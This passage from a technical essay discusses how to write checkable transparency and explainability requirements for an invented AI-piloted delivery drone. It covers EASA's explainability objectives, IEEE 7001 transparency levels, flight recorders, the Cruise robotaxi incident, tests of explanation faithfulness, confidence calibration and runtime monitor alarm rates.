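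| Teamwork: who does what | Handovers trace back to sensor inputs | Handovers happen at logical points in diverse scenarios | The user can see the division of work and when it is safe to take over |

A sixth facet, the system's awareness of the human's state, appears in the original table, but its entries are empty.

The facets cover information that the three levels can miss. A supervisor who knows what an aircraft is doing, why, and what comes next may still not know that its camera works badly in fog (environment) or that a colleague has taken over two of the aircraft (teamwork). The facets also help separate what to teach from what to display. Lyons and colleagues would explain how the system reaches its results mainly in training, because that much detail could overload an operator in a demanding situation. Progress on the task and changes in the environment have to appear live. They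 compare this to a car's satellite navigation, which shows the route and the car's position, and announces when it is recalculating or has lost its signal.

The table's entries vary considerably in quality as requirements. Those for testers come closest to something an assessor could check. The designer's entries rely heavily on tracing behaviour back to code, which suits conventional software much better than a learned component. "Easy to use" is a weak requirement because every applicant will believe it of its own product. The table is therefore most useful as a checklist of people and topics. It was also early in separating the audiences, as the standard IEEE 7001 later did.

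### EASA's five attributes

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper states that each explanation given to a user should be understandable, relevant, at the right level of detail, timely and valid. How much explanation the user needs depends on the system's level. At Level 1A, EASA considers existing design rules sufficient, and at Level 3B there is no user. For Level 3A, where the drone belongs, Issue 2 states only that a person needs an appropriate level of explanation or information to override the system. EASA wrote the detailed objectives, numbered from EXP-10, for lower levels, but they suit the drone well enough.

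Under EXP-10, the applicant should determine how much explanation the user needs for each output that matters to a task. The applicant can decide that some outputs need none. For example, a change of route needs explaining, but a small correction for wind does not.

EXP-11 calls for clear and unambiguous explanations. The expected way of complying also requires that the user perceive the explanation correctly, understand it in the context of the task, and be better able to act on it.

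Under EXP-12, an explanation is relevant if the person receiving it can use it to judge whether the decision was appropriate. EASA suggests six things it might contain:

- the goal of the decision
- the assumptions and context of the system's training
- its usual way of reasoning
- the features of the situation it considered
- the trade-offs it made
- the sources of its data

Nobody could read all six about a reroute in five seconds. The supervisor can learn beforehand how the system was trained and how it usually reasons, and the screen can show the goal and the feature that caused the detour, in this case the storm.

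Under EXP-13, the applicant sets the level of detail of explanations according to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system. The first three factors make sense, but adjusting for trust is risky. EASA reasons that someone who trusts the system may accept a shorter explanation, while someone who doesn't may ask for more. A supervisor who trusts the component too much would therefore see the least information and be the least likely to notice a bad route.

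Under EXP-14, users should be able to change the level of detail where the system allows customisation. The designer can set a default, users can choose their own setting in advance, or the system can adapt the level to the situation within limits the designer sets. The drone company should probably exempt any information that the veto depends on. Otherwise a supervisor could hide the school names to tidy the map and forget to restore them.

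### Before, during or after

Under EXP-15, the applicant should define when each explanation becomes available, given how urgent the situation is, what the user needs and how the decision affects the operation. Users should also be able to request an explanation, or more detail, when they need it (EXP-16).

Training can explain some of the system's behaviour before the system is running. EASA calls what users learn this way "latent explainability", because they can use it later to interpret the system's behaviour themselves. For example, if supervisors know that the component always turns away from the wind when it avoids a storm, the screen doesn't have to show this each time.

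During operation, the applicant chooses between three moments:

- Before the action, when the outcome affects how the operation proceeds. EASA's example is an AI that can lower an aircraft's landing gear. The crew should know first, because lowering it changes how the aircraft performs. Advance notice also avoids startling people.
- During the action, for strategic information with a long-term effect. If the component diverts an aircraft to another depot for the rest of the day, the supervisor can learn the reasons while it is on its way.
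- After the action, when the user asks for an explanation then, when the designer has a justified reason to delay it, or when it would help to reinforce trust and update the user's picture of the situation.

EASA also places time-critical situations in the "after" group, reasoning that a real-time explanation would not help the user. But under EXP-13 it recommends concise explanations in time-critical situations, so that users can follow what the system is doing. These positions are consistent if the timing of an explanation depends on whether the safety argument relies on the user to act. The supervisor can do nothing in time when an aircraft swerves to avoid a bird, so the explanation can wait. But if the aircraft turns towards a school, the supervisor has to act and must get a short explanation before the turn or as it begins.

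The remaining two objectives for users concern the system's limits. Under EXP-18, training and instructions must include procedures for handling the runtime monitors' output on operating conditions and the component's confidence. Under EXP-19, the system must inform users of unsafe operating conditions early enough for them to take corrective action. A "low confidence" light would meet neither objective if nobody had taught the supervisor what to do when it came on. EXP-17, on whether the explanation is valid, needs a different kind of evidence, because a supervisor can understand an explanation that is false.

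The company can use EASA's attributes to form good questions about a display it has already sketched, but the attributes do not include numerical values for any of the answers.

### A form that an assessor can check

Researchers have proposed several standard forms for explainability requirements. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) specifies to whom a system must be explainable, in what context and with respect to what, and puts timing in a separate requirement. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022) records the explanation's audience, trigger and minimum content, along with a sample text. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (2025) uses formal logic to specify which participant must know the cause of an event, and when. In its example, whenever an auction closes, a losing bidder must know why they lost.

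These forms cover the audience, the content, the situation and the timing. The drone also needs an effect and a pass mark. The developers interviewed for *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) complained of the same gap in real requirements, along with vague wording and too little detail. A checkable requirement for an operator has six parts:

| Part | For the drone's veto | What could pass without it |
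|---|---|---|
| Who | A trained supervisor on an ordinary shift | A test in which the software's own engineer does the vetoing |
| What information | The aircraft, its new route, the schools on it and the time left | A message that reads "route changed" |
| In which situation | One bad reroute, with four aircraft in flight | A test with one aircraft and nothing else to do |
| By when | 28 seconds after the new route appears | A correct veto after the aircraft has passed the school |
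| To what effect | The supervisor overrules the component | A display that nobody uses |
| With what pass mark | At least 95% of bad reroutes | A single successful demonstration |

"The system shall be transparent" then becomes five requirements. All the figures in them are invented. A reroute is bad if it crosses an occupied site and good otherwise. Each requirement applies to a trained operator with four aircraft in flight.

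1. In at least 95% of bad reroutes, the operator overrules the component within 28 seconds of the new route appearing.
2. In at least 99% of reroutes, good or bad, the operator can correctly name the aircraft, the reason for the detour and every occupied site on the new route within 20 seconds of the route appearing.
3. In at least 90% of good reroutes, the operator lets the component's choice stand.
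4. In at least 999 of 1,000 reroutes, within one second of the component choosing a route, the main screen shows the aircraft, the old and new routes, the sites crossed, the reason, the time left to veto and what the aircraft will do if vetoed. Other details appear only when the operator asks for them.
5. When conditions leave the operational design domain, or the component's confidence falls below its limit, an alert names the limit and the operator starts the trained procedure within 15 seconds, in at least 95% of cases.

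The credited action still needs 99% of vetoes within 34 seconds, even if the display meets requirement 1. If response times follow a normal distribution, a display that just meets requirement 1 would also meet the 99% requirement, with about 0.4% of vetoes coming too late. Real response times often have a long tail, because the supervisor is sometimes on the phone, so the company has to test both. At 95% confidence, testing requirement 1 takes 59 trials without a late veto, compared with 299 for the credited action, so the company can repeat the shorter test each time it changes the screen.

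Requirement 3 is needed because a supervisor who vetoed every reroute would fully satisfy requirement 1. Chen and colleagues sort outcomes by whether the machine was right and what the person did. A transparent interface should lead people to accept correct suggestions and override wrong ones, but they do not expect it to raise trust, since an operator who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less. In one of their cases, the person rightly rejects the machine's choice and then makes a wrong adjustment. The drone's supervisor can only veto, so the company has to make sure that the fallback route doesn't cross another school.

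The company has to limit requirement 1 to one bad reroute at a time, because if two vetoes were needed at once, the second would go out after about 31 seconds on average, even with the faster display. It also needs a requirement on the aircraft, for example that the second aircraft circles until the supervisor has dealt with the first.

### Requirements that a useless display can pass

On its own, requirement 4 has the most common fault, since it covers what appears on the screen but not what the operator understands. An assessor with a stopwatch and a screenshot could confirm that it was met even if the reason appeared as "RTE CHG WX 3" in small grey type. Such a requirement may be enough for a different audience. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* gives the example of a letter telling a credit card applicant that an automated system made the decision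 and which data it used. The applicant has time to reread the letter and ask a friend about it, but the supervisor has only seconds. Only requirement 2 would test whether the supervisor had understood the message.

Requirements that flood the operator are often well intended. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020), on supervising teams of drones, describes providing a rationale for every decision as critical. Suppose each of the four aircraft adjusts its height, speed or course 40 times an hour. The supervisor would receive 160 explanations an hour, or one about every 22 seconds. At five seconds each, reading them would take more than 13 minutes of every hour. Nearly all would be about harmless adjustments, so the supervisor would learn to ignore them, including the one about a school.

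Packing information into less space doesn't necessarily help. Chen and colleagues describe an icon that used colours, panels and positions to combine five kinds of evidence about trust and risk. They warn that it has too many combinations to remember, and that two of them may differ in only one small detail. Even one extra item can do harm. In an experiment described in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, telling people the reason for a route change helped them, but adding the age of the information undid the benefit.

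The right amount of detail also depends on how well the operator knows the task and on the phase of the task. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) notes that people who know a task well can infer what a machine intends from very slight cues, while planning and uncertain phases call for more detail. A requirement that sets a single level of detail will therefore be wrong for some situations.

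A time limit doesn't cover delays that occur before the timing starts. Requirement 1 counts from the moment the new route appears, so if the map took ten seconds to update, the supervisor could pass every trial while real aircraft reached the school. Requirement 4 covers that delay by counting from the moment the component chooses the route, and the one second it allows comes out of the supervisor's six-second margin.

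An explanation can also come too early to be useful. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot lost its way while guiding people through a virtual building, and later offered to lead them out in an emergency. An apology or explanation straight after the mistake had no effect on their trust, but the same words just before they decided whether to follow the robot restored it completely, even though the robot was no better at finding its way. A well-timed explanation of a bad reroute could also persuade the supervisor not to correct it, which would fail requirement 1 however clear the explanation was.

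## Writing transparency requirements for certifiers, investigators and the public

The company has to write separate transparency requirements for certifiers, investigators and the public. The supervisor's screen would be of little use to a certifier deciding whether to allow the first delivery, or to an investigator after a crash, when the aircraft may be in pieces. People who live under the route may only want to know what is flying over them and whether it is filming.

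### Five groups and five levels

The main standard for this work is IEEE 7001-2021, published by IEEE, a professional body for engineers. IEEE (2022) lists it as active and offers it for free. The standard covers robots, vehicles and software such as chatbots, and has a separate scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

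In *IEEE P7001* (2021), Winfield, Booth and colleagues explain the draft version. (Alan Winfield chaired the working group that wrote it.) They give two of the scales in shortened form, as they apply to robots:

| Level | Users get | Accident investigators get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and plays back the situation around the robot |
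| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in an open or industry-standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined in the draft | Tools that help them visualise the log |

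Level 1 is roughly what a well-designed robot already had in 2021, while some of the higher levels called for techniques that were still research topics. Each level for investigators includes the ones below it, but the levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer can provide the simulation instead of the manual. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarises level 5 for users as a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context.

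For the public, level 1 means the machine identifies itself as a machine, and level 2 adds information about the data it collects. Certifiers start with documents on how the maker verified and validated the system. At higher levels they may get a simulation, the source code, and whatever they need to repeat the tests. The lawyers' scale is mostly about the company. It runs from certified quality management through an ethical risk assessment and ethical governance to complete audit trails.

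A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a decent manual and no other transparency measures would comply. Winfield and colleagues therefore warn that stating only that a system complies would be misleading. They would use an ethical risk assessment to decide which levels a system needs.

### A vacuum cleaner, specified and assessed

The standard provides two procedures. A *System Transparency Specification* sets the transparency levels a system needs, before or during design. A *System Transparency Assessment* measures the levels an existing system has reached. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the assessment with a fictional robot teddy bear, and the specification with a fictional company, nextVac, that wants to sell robot vacuum cleaners to hospitals and care homes. The table below uses their required levels for nextVac, but the assessment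 shown there is invented to illustrate what the company would do after building the robot.

| Group | Required | Achieved (invented) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: manual and interactive online guide | 1 and 2 | None |
| Public | 1 and 2: lights and sounds show what the robot is doing, visible cues show where its sensors are, and public information explains the data it stores | 1 | No public information about the data |
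| Certifiers | 3: description of the system and its validation, plus a simulation | 2 | No simulation |
| Investigators | 3: standard-format log with high-level decisions | 2 | Decisions logged, but in nextVac's own format |
| Lawyers | 4: quality certification, ethical risk assessment, ethical governance and audit trails | 4 | None |

The company can close the first gap with a web page. The simulation will take longer, and nextVac may have to delay its application until the certifier has one. The investigators' gap may be a mistake in the specification. Winfield and colleagues note that robots in general had no standard log format, though at least one was in draft, so nextVac may have set a level that nobody could reach. It could wait for a standard format, or lower the required level and record why.

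That gap also shows how coarse the scale is. The invented log records the robot's decisions, which an investigator would badly want, but it scores the same as a log without them.

The specification is at least as useful for the levels it leaves out as for those it includes. nextVac doesn't require levels 4 and 5 for investigators because its robot has few behaviours and does not learn. The drone company could not give that reason and would need at least level 4, because its component weighs storms, batteries and schools against each other, and nobody watching from the ground could tell which of them determined a route.

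### What the levels measure

IEEE describes its levels as measurable and testable. That is true in a narrow sense, because an assessor only has to decide whether the required feature is present. For example, two assessors should nearly always agree on whether a robot has a "why did you just do that?" button.

But the draft's own definition of transparency also requires the information to be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form meaningful to the person receiving it. None of the draft's levels for users includes a test of whether the user understood. A button that answered every question with "route cost minimised" could arguably reach level 3. So could a drone that gave a perfect explanation after it had passed the school, since the level sets no time limit.

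The levels also don't test whether explanations are truthful. For a medical diagnosis system, one of its own examples, the standard calls for interactive information on how the system works and answers to "why?" and "what if?" questions. Winikoff and colleagues point out that this doesn't cover how anyone would know that an explanation matched the system's actual reasons. They included that question in their own scoresheet, which they tried on six systems. ChatGPT, asked to recommend activities for visitors to a city, could answer many kinds of question about its choices, but nothing showed that the answers were its real reasons.

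A higher level is not always better for users, either. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which tools for explaining a model made people over-confident in it. The levels are only ranks, so averaging the five scales into one transparency score would be meaningless.

Checking for presence is still useful because it takes little effort and catches things that are missing altogether. The teddy bear's risk assessment found that the toy had no event log, which would have made accidents nearly impossible to investigate. Presence also matters more to experts than to users. A certifier can send back an unclear document and an investigator can spend weeks on an awkward log, but neither can use a record that doesn't exist. The levels are therefore a reasonable measure for experts but a poor one for users and the public.

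Published uses of the standard are scarce, even in 2025 and 2026, so there is little practical experience to compare with this judgement. In *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, Heinisch, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024) put explanatory signs designed to IEEE 7001 beside a shop robot for 21 of their 146 participants, and measured physiological signals and emotions. A hidden person chose what the robot said, so the study hardly tested transparency in an autonomous system. Winikoff and colleagues assessed six real systems, but they used their own scoresheet, which nobody else had yet tried.

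The drone company can use the levels to decide what to provide and then add a test of whether it works. For example, with invented figures:

- **Certifiers:** An independent engineer, given the company's test scripts, data and software, can reproduce at least 48 of 50 randomly chosen test results within two weeks.
- **Investigators:** An investigator who has never worked for the company, using only the recorder and the tools supplied with it, can find the cause of at least nine of ten staged incidents within five days.
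- **Public:** After two minutes with the company's web page, at least 80% of residents under the route can say what the drone records and how to report a problem.

### What the recorder must keep

The second of these requirements depends on what the drone records. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper has two objectives on recording. EXP-08 requires the applicant to include the runtime monitors' results in the recorded data. EXP-09 requires the applicant to provide a way to record and retrieve whatever is needed to explain, after the event, how the system behaved and interacted with its user.

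EASA distinguishes three purposes:

| Purpose | Who uses the data | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring safe use | The organisation that operates the system | Whether operations are safe and corrective measures are working |
| Continuing safety assessment | The applicant, usually the maker | Unexpected behaviour, trouble between the system and its users, and inputs that drift away from the original assumptions |
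| Accident investigation | Official safety investigators | The sequence of events that led to the accident |

For the first two purposes, the data must show what each deviation from expected behaviour was, when it happened and, where applicable, how severe it was. Analysts must also be able to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it. The data must be stored long enough to reveal trends. Suppose the invented drone fleet has one bad reroute a week. If the share vetoed late rose from 1% to 5%, there would be about two more late vetoes a year, and a company that kept each month's data separately would probably never notice.

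Accident investigators must be able to reconstruct all the system's inputs and outputs before the accident, and to find any unexpected behaviour that helps explain it. They must also be able to identify when communication between the person and the system broke down. EASA accepts that this may mean recording voices, or images of the user at work. For example, if the drone's supervisor vetoed a route too late, the aircraft's own data could not show whether the map had frozen or the supervisor was on the phone.

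Recording must start automatically before or when the system begins operating, and continue at least until it stops. The drone company should keep recording after the component stops. If the monitor switches the component off and a simple fallback program lands the aircraft, a recorder that stopped with the component would miss the landing.

An airborne system also needs memory that survives a crash and keeps its data for a long time without power, as well as a way to find the wreck and tools to read damaged memory. The first two purposes don't require crash protection. The AI system doesn't have to do the recording itself, and EASA often prefers a separate recorder.

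These objectives still matter, although EASA has since published Proposed Issue 03, because *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which outlines EASA's planned rules, bases those rules on Issue 2. Other fields are moving in a similar direction. UN rules for automated driving require manufacturers to report on vehicles in service, and the draft European standard *prEN 18229-1* has separate headings for logging events for hazard analysis, for monitoring products after sale, and for monitoring by the organisations that use them.

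### From what happened to why

According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, simple event recorders in driverless cars showed what went wrong in an accident but not why. The same can happen with a much fuller log. Suppose the drone's log shows a storm ahead, the old route, and a new route that crosses an occupied school. At least three faults could have produced those entries:

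- The school was missing from the drone's map.
- The component knew about the school but wrongly took it to be empty.
- The component knew that children were there and rated the storm as the greater danger.

The first fault calls for a new map and the second for better data on school hours. The third calls for a change to how the component weighs risks, and probably for grounding the fleet in the meantime. To tell the faults apart, investigators need a record of some of the steps between input and output, such as the sites the component took into account, the routes it rejected and the score it gave each one.

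Replaying the flight can recover part of this. If the company has kept every input, the exact software version and the component's internal state, investigators can rerun the decision with the school marked as occupied and see whether the route changes. That is a good reason to record more than inputs and outputs. But replay needs far more data than most logs hold, and it is harder if the component uses random numbers or has kept learning since the flight.

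EASA's EXP-09 calls for the data needed to *explain* behaviour, but the detailed guidance on accidents mentions only inputs, outputs, interactions and unexpected behaviour. An applicant could argue that a log without reasons is enough. Level 4 for investigators in IEEE 7001 requires the reasons too, although the working group debated whether a system should supply an interpretation of events, since that can introduce errors or bias. The company should therefore record the raw data as well as the reasons, so that investigators can check one against the other.

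### What Cruise told the regulators

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, reported that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and had pulled over in response. A log of only speed and steering would have shown the car stopping and moving off again, but not why. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

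The regulators' problem was with what Cruise told them. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials on October 3. At those meetings, Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. They tried to play a video of the crash, intending it to show what had happened, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly. Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator also left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information.

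Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, and did not find that Cruise's staff had set out to deceive the regulators. That may be fair to the individuals, but the effect on the regulators was much the same. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty for its incomplete reports. In November it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

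A better recorder would not have changed this, because the company already had the facts. The draft of IEEE 7001 covers information from a system's designers as well as from the system itself, and requires that information to be honest. But its levels for lawyers check that a company has governance procedures and audit trails, which don't guarantee that anyone will volunteer the worst part of what happened.

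The drone company can write that duty as a requirement. Within 24 hours of any injury, a named manager must send the authority a written account of everything the aircraft did until it came to rest, including any harm it caused, and list what the company does not yet know. The company can rehearse this with a staged crash, and an outsider can compare the account with the recorder's data.

### Trade secrets, privacy and security

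Companies have some good reasons not to disclose everything, since a certifier may want source code and details of the training data that competitors would also like to see. The usual answer is to let the certifier inspect these in confidence and give the public the operating limits and the incident record. That works for most things, although the public then has to trust the certifier's reading of evidence it can't see.

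The company should also have to justify separately each piece of information it withholds. Winikoff and colleagues suggest asking how reluctant developers might be to reveal a weakness in their system's performance. A competitor could profit from the drone's route-planning code but would gain little from learning that its camera works badly in fog. The hospital and the certifier most need to know about the camera's weakness.

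Privacy requirements are harder to write. nextVac promises that its robot's log will hold no personal data, but the drone company can't promise that if its recorder captures the supervisor's voice and its cameras film people's gardens. It can delete footage after a fixed period unless there has been an incident, and restrict who may view it. The restriction matters because EASA allows one recorder to serve more than one purpose. Official investigators use the data to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, but a manager with access to the same recording could use it to discipline the supervisor.

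Deciding what is safe to publish has also become harder. In May 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board shared transcripts and an image of a sound spectrum from the cockpit recorder of UPS Flight 2976, a cargo plane that crashed in Louisville in November 2025. Miller (2026) reports in *NTSB Halts Public Docket After AI Reconstruction of Private Cockpit Audio* that the board suspended its public file system after someone used AI to reconstruct the audio. Before publishing a record, an organisation now has to consider what others could reconstruct from it as well as what it plainly shows.

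Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that security also conflicts with transparency, since secrecy is often the first line of defence. If the drone company published the exact confidence level at which its aircraft makes an emergency landing, a thief could dazzle the camera to force a landing and collect the drugs. The company can tell the public that the aircraft lands when its sensors fail, and give the exact threshold only to the certifier. Because the threshold can leak, the certifier should also ask for evidence that the cargo stays safe from a thief who knows it.

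## Checking that what the system says about itself is true

The supervisor's screen can meet every requirement described so far and still be wrong. Suppose the invented drone turns north because low sun has dazzled its camera, but the screen reads "storm ahead, rerouting north". The message is plausible because there is a storm ahead. The supervisor reads it in time, repeats the reason when an assessor asks, and lets the route stand. An assessor who treats the screen's message as the correct answer will count this as a pass, because nobody has compared the message with what the component actually did.

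EXP-17 addresses this gap in one sentence, which says that the applicant should ensure that the explanation of each output relevant to a task is valid. EASA's *Concept Paper* suggests ways to make explanations clear, relevant, suitably detailed and timely, but no way to make them true. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds more generally that developers have objectives to meet but no regulatory guidance on which tools to use. The drone company therefore has to devise its own tests for its system's explanations, confidence figures and alarms.

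### Explaining the model and explaining one output

Under EXP-03, the applicant documents the methods it will use to explain the learned model as a whole, its individual outputs, or both. For examples, EASA refers to *CoDANN II*, its 2021 report with the company Daedalean. To study a whole image-recognition network, an engineer can look for the pictures that make one part of it respond most strongly. If a part that should detect storm clouds responds just as strongly to snowy hills, the engineer has found a fault before any flight. To explain one output, the engineer can produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected it, or fit a simple formula that imitates the network for similar inputs.

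Certifiers mostly need to understand the whole model, because they are approving all its future decisions, while supervisors and investigators need to understand particular outputs. Evidence about how the model works overall is weak evidence about why it produced a particular output, and vice versa. For example, a network that generally detects storms well may still have made a particular turn because of glare.

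SHAP, a common method for explaining single outputs, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose the component scores a detour at 10 when its inputs include both a storm and a low battery, 6 with only the storm, 2 with only the low battery and 0 with neither. The storm adds 6 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 7. The battery's share is 3. The shares add up to the score, but they depend on what the analyst feeds the component in place of the missing storm. Clear sky and average weather will generally give different shares. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, call SHAP a cornerstone of such methods but warn that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation of their own.

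### Changing something to see whether the explanation follows

An explanation is *faithful* if the factors it names are the ones that produced the output. Nobody has a list of a neural network's actual factors to compare an explanation with, so testers change the model or its input and check whether the explanation changes as it should.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, depend on what the classifier has learned. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, until the networks could no longer recognise anything. A map that depended on what the network had learned should have changed completely. Some kinds of map did, but those from a popular method called guided backpropagation barely changed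 when the upper layers were scrambled. These maps looked convincing because they outlined the object in the picture, much as an edge detector does, and an edge detector uses no information from the classifier. Passing this check shows only that a map depends on the model, so it is a minimum standard.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation of a model's behaviour by whether it helps to predict what the model will do when the input changes. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. The proposed explanation was that the names "max" and "min" caused the error. Renaming them "a" and "b", which leaves the calculation the same, cut the errors to 1 in 30. An AI agent ran 5 to 15 such experiments on each odd behaviour, at a cost of $1 to $2 per investigation.

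The drone company can run similar experiments on recorded flights by deleting the storm from the input and rerunning the decision. If the aircraft still turns north, something else was enough to turn it. The company then restores the storm, removes the glare and reruns the decision. If the aircraft now keeps to its old route, the displayed reason was false. If it turns north both times, the storm and the glare were each sufficient, and a message that names only the storm is true but incomplete.

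The edited inputs have to be realistic. Deleting a storm but leaving its winds in the data creates a situation that never occurs, so the component's response to it is poor evidence of how it behaves on real flights.

The requirement might read, "In at least 95% of detours, the aircraft keeps to its old route when testers remove every displayed reason, and still makes the detour when they remove anything else." The 95% pass mark is only an example. Testing 59 randomly chosen detours without a failure would support the requirement at 95% confidence. Testers can't remove everything else, so the company also has to list what they will try removing. The list will omit any factor nobody thought of, which could include glare.

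### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by replacing the opaque model with an interpretable one. In a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and its users don't know which cases those are.

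Rudin also disputes the assumption that interpretable models are less accurate. American courts have used a proprietary program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A list of three short rules, based on age, sex and the number of previous offences, predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS does. Many models often fit the same data equally well, and Rudin reasons that at least one of them is likely to be simple.

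One reply is that such examples come from tables whose columns already mean something. A camera image is millions of brightness values, and no short list of rules can identify a storm from them. Vinuesa and colleagues assume that opaque networks outperform interpretable substitutes in modern scientific work. For images, Rudin proposes a network that classifies a picture by its resemblance to stored examples, such as the wing of a particular bird. But Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that changes people can hardly see, such as image compression, can alter which examples the network treats as similar. The network's measure of similarity is therefore different from the one a person reading the explanation would assume.

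The philosopher Alex John London replied in 2019 that doctors are right to prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. This is a good argument where a trial can show whether a system works, but it is weaker for an autonomous aircraft, because such a trial could take hundreds of thousands of years.

Rudin's argument seems right for choosing the drone's routes, but less so for reading its camera images. The company could choose routes with a plain sum of penalties for storm risk, distance, battery use and occupied sites, and use a neural network only to detect clouds and aircraft. The screen could then show the penalties that decided the route, with no second model to explain the first. The explanation would still be wrong whenever the network misclassified a hill as a storm, but the company would know which part to test. EASA observes that aviation's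 safety standards are already leading some applicants towards AI based on explicit knowledge, and its Proposed Issue 03 extended its guidance to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic.

### Whether 99% means 99%

EXP-04 requires that the system can report a confidence level for its output, based on measurements or a calculation of uncertainty. This figure is *calibrated* if it matches how often the system is right. For example, nine in ten outputs marked 90% should be correct.

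The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the outputs into groups by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that were correct, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |correctᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of outputs in group i, N is the total, correctᵢ is the share of the group that was correct, and confidenceᵢ is its average confidence.

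Suppose the drone displays, beside each detour, its confidence that the storm will stay off the new route. The company compares 1,000 past detours with the weather that followed (all figures invented):

| Average confidence | Detours | Storm stayed off | Share correct | Gap (points) | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 300 | 264 | 88% | 2 | 0.6 |
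| 99% | 400 | 384 | 96% | 3 | 1.2 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 858 | | | **3.3** |

An error of 3.3 percentage points is more serious than it looks. Storms reached 4% of the routes marked 99%, four times as many as the display implied, and a supervisor has the least reason to check those routes.

The average can also hide a dangerous condition. Suppose 40 of the 400 detours marked 99% were over hills, where the weather radar works badly, and 12 of the 16 errors happened there. The 99% figure would then be about right elsewhere, with 4 errors in 360 detours, but the system would be wrong on 30% of detours over hills.

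A confidence figure can have a low calibration error and still be useless. If the component displayed 85.8% beside every detour, its calibration error would be zero, because 858 of the 1,000 were correct, but the supervisor would learn nothing about which detours to doubt. The company therefore also has to measure how well the figure separates correct outputs from wrong ones, for example by how often a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless figure scores 50% on this measure, counting ties as half.

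Neural networks are often overconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo and colleagues corrected much of the error by dividing the network's raw scores by a single number, fitted on data held back from training. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues reported that calibration generally deteriorates as inputs move away from the training data, even after this kind of correction. The network's stated confidence is therefore least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, which are also where the supervisor has the greatest need for it.

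A better requirement for the drone would apply to the detours in its highest confidence group, those marked 99% or more. No more than one in 100 of these may meet the storm, with hills and flat ground counted separately. Showing this with 95% statistical confidence takes 299 such detours over each kind of ground, none of which meets the storm.

### Why most alarms are false

Three objectives require the system to be able to monitor, at runtime, whether its inputs are within the operational design domain (EXP-05), its outputs are within their performance limits (EXP-06) and its confidence is within the specified level (EXP-07). For the drone, these monitors might catch wind above the limit, a turn too tight for the aircraft or confidence below 80%. The objectives don't set a detection rate or a limit on false alarms.

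Suppose one decision in 500 is outside the domain, and the monitor catches 95% of those but also raises an alarm on 1% of the decisions inside it. In 500,000 decisions, 1,000 are outside, and the monitor catches 950 of them. It also raises 4,990 false alarms on the other 499,000, so only 16% of its 5,940 alarms are real. A maker could still truthfully advertise this monitor as 95% sensitive with a 1% false alarm rate.

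The same calculation shows which improvements help:

| Monitor | Share caught | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 95% | 1% | 16% |
| Perfect detection | 100% | 1% | 17% |
| A tenth of the false alarms | 95% | 0.1% | 66% |
| Two monitors, alarm if either triggers | 99.75% | 1.99% | 9% |
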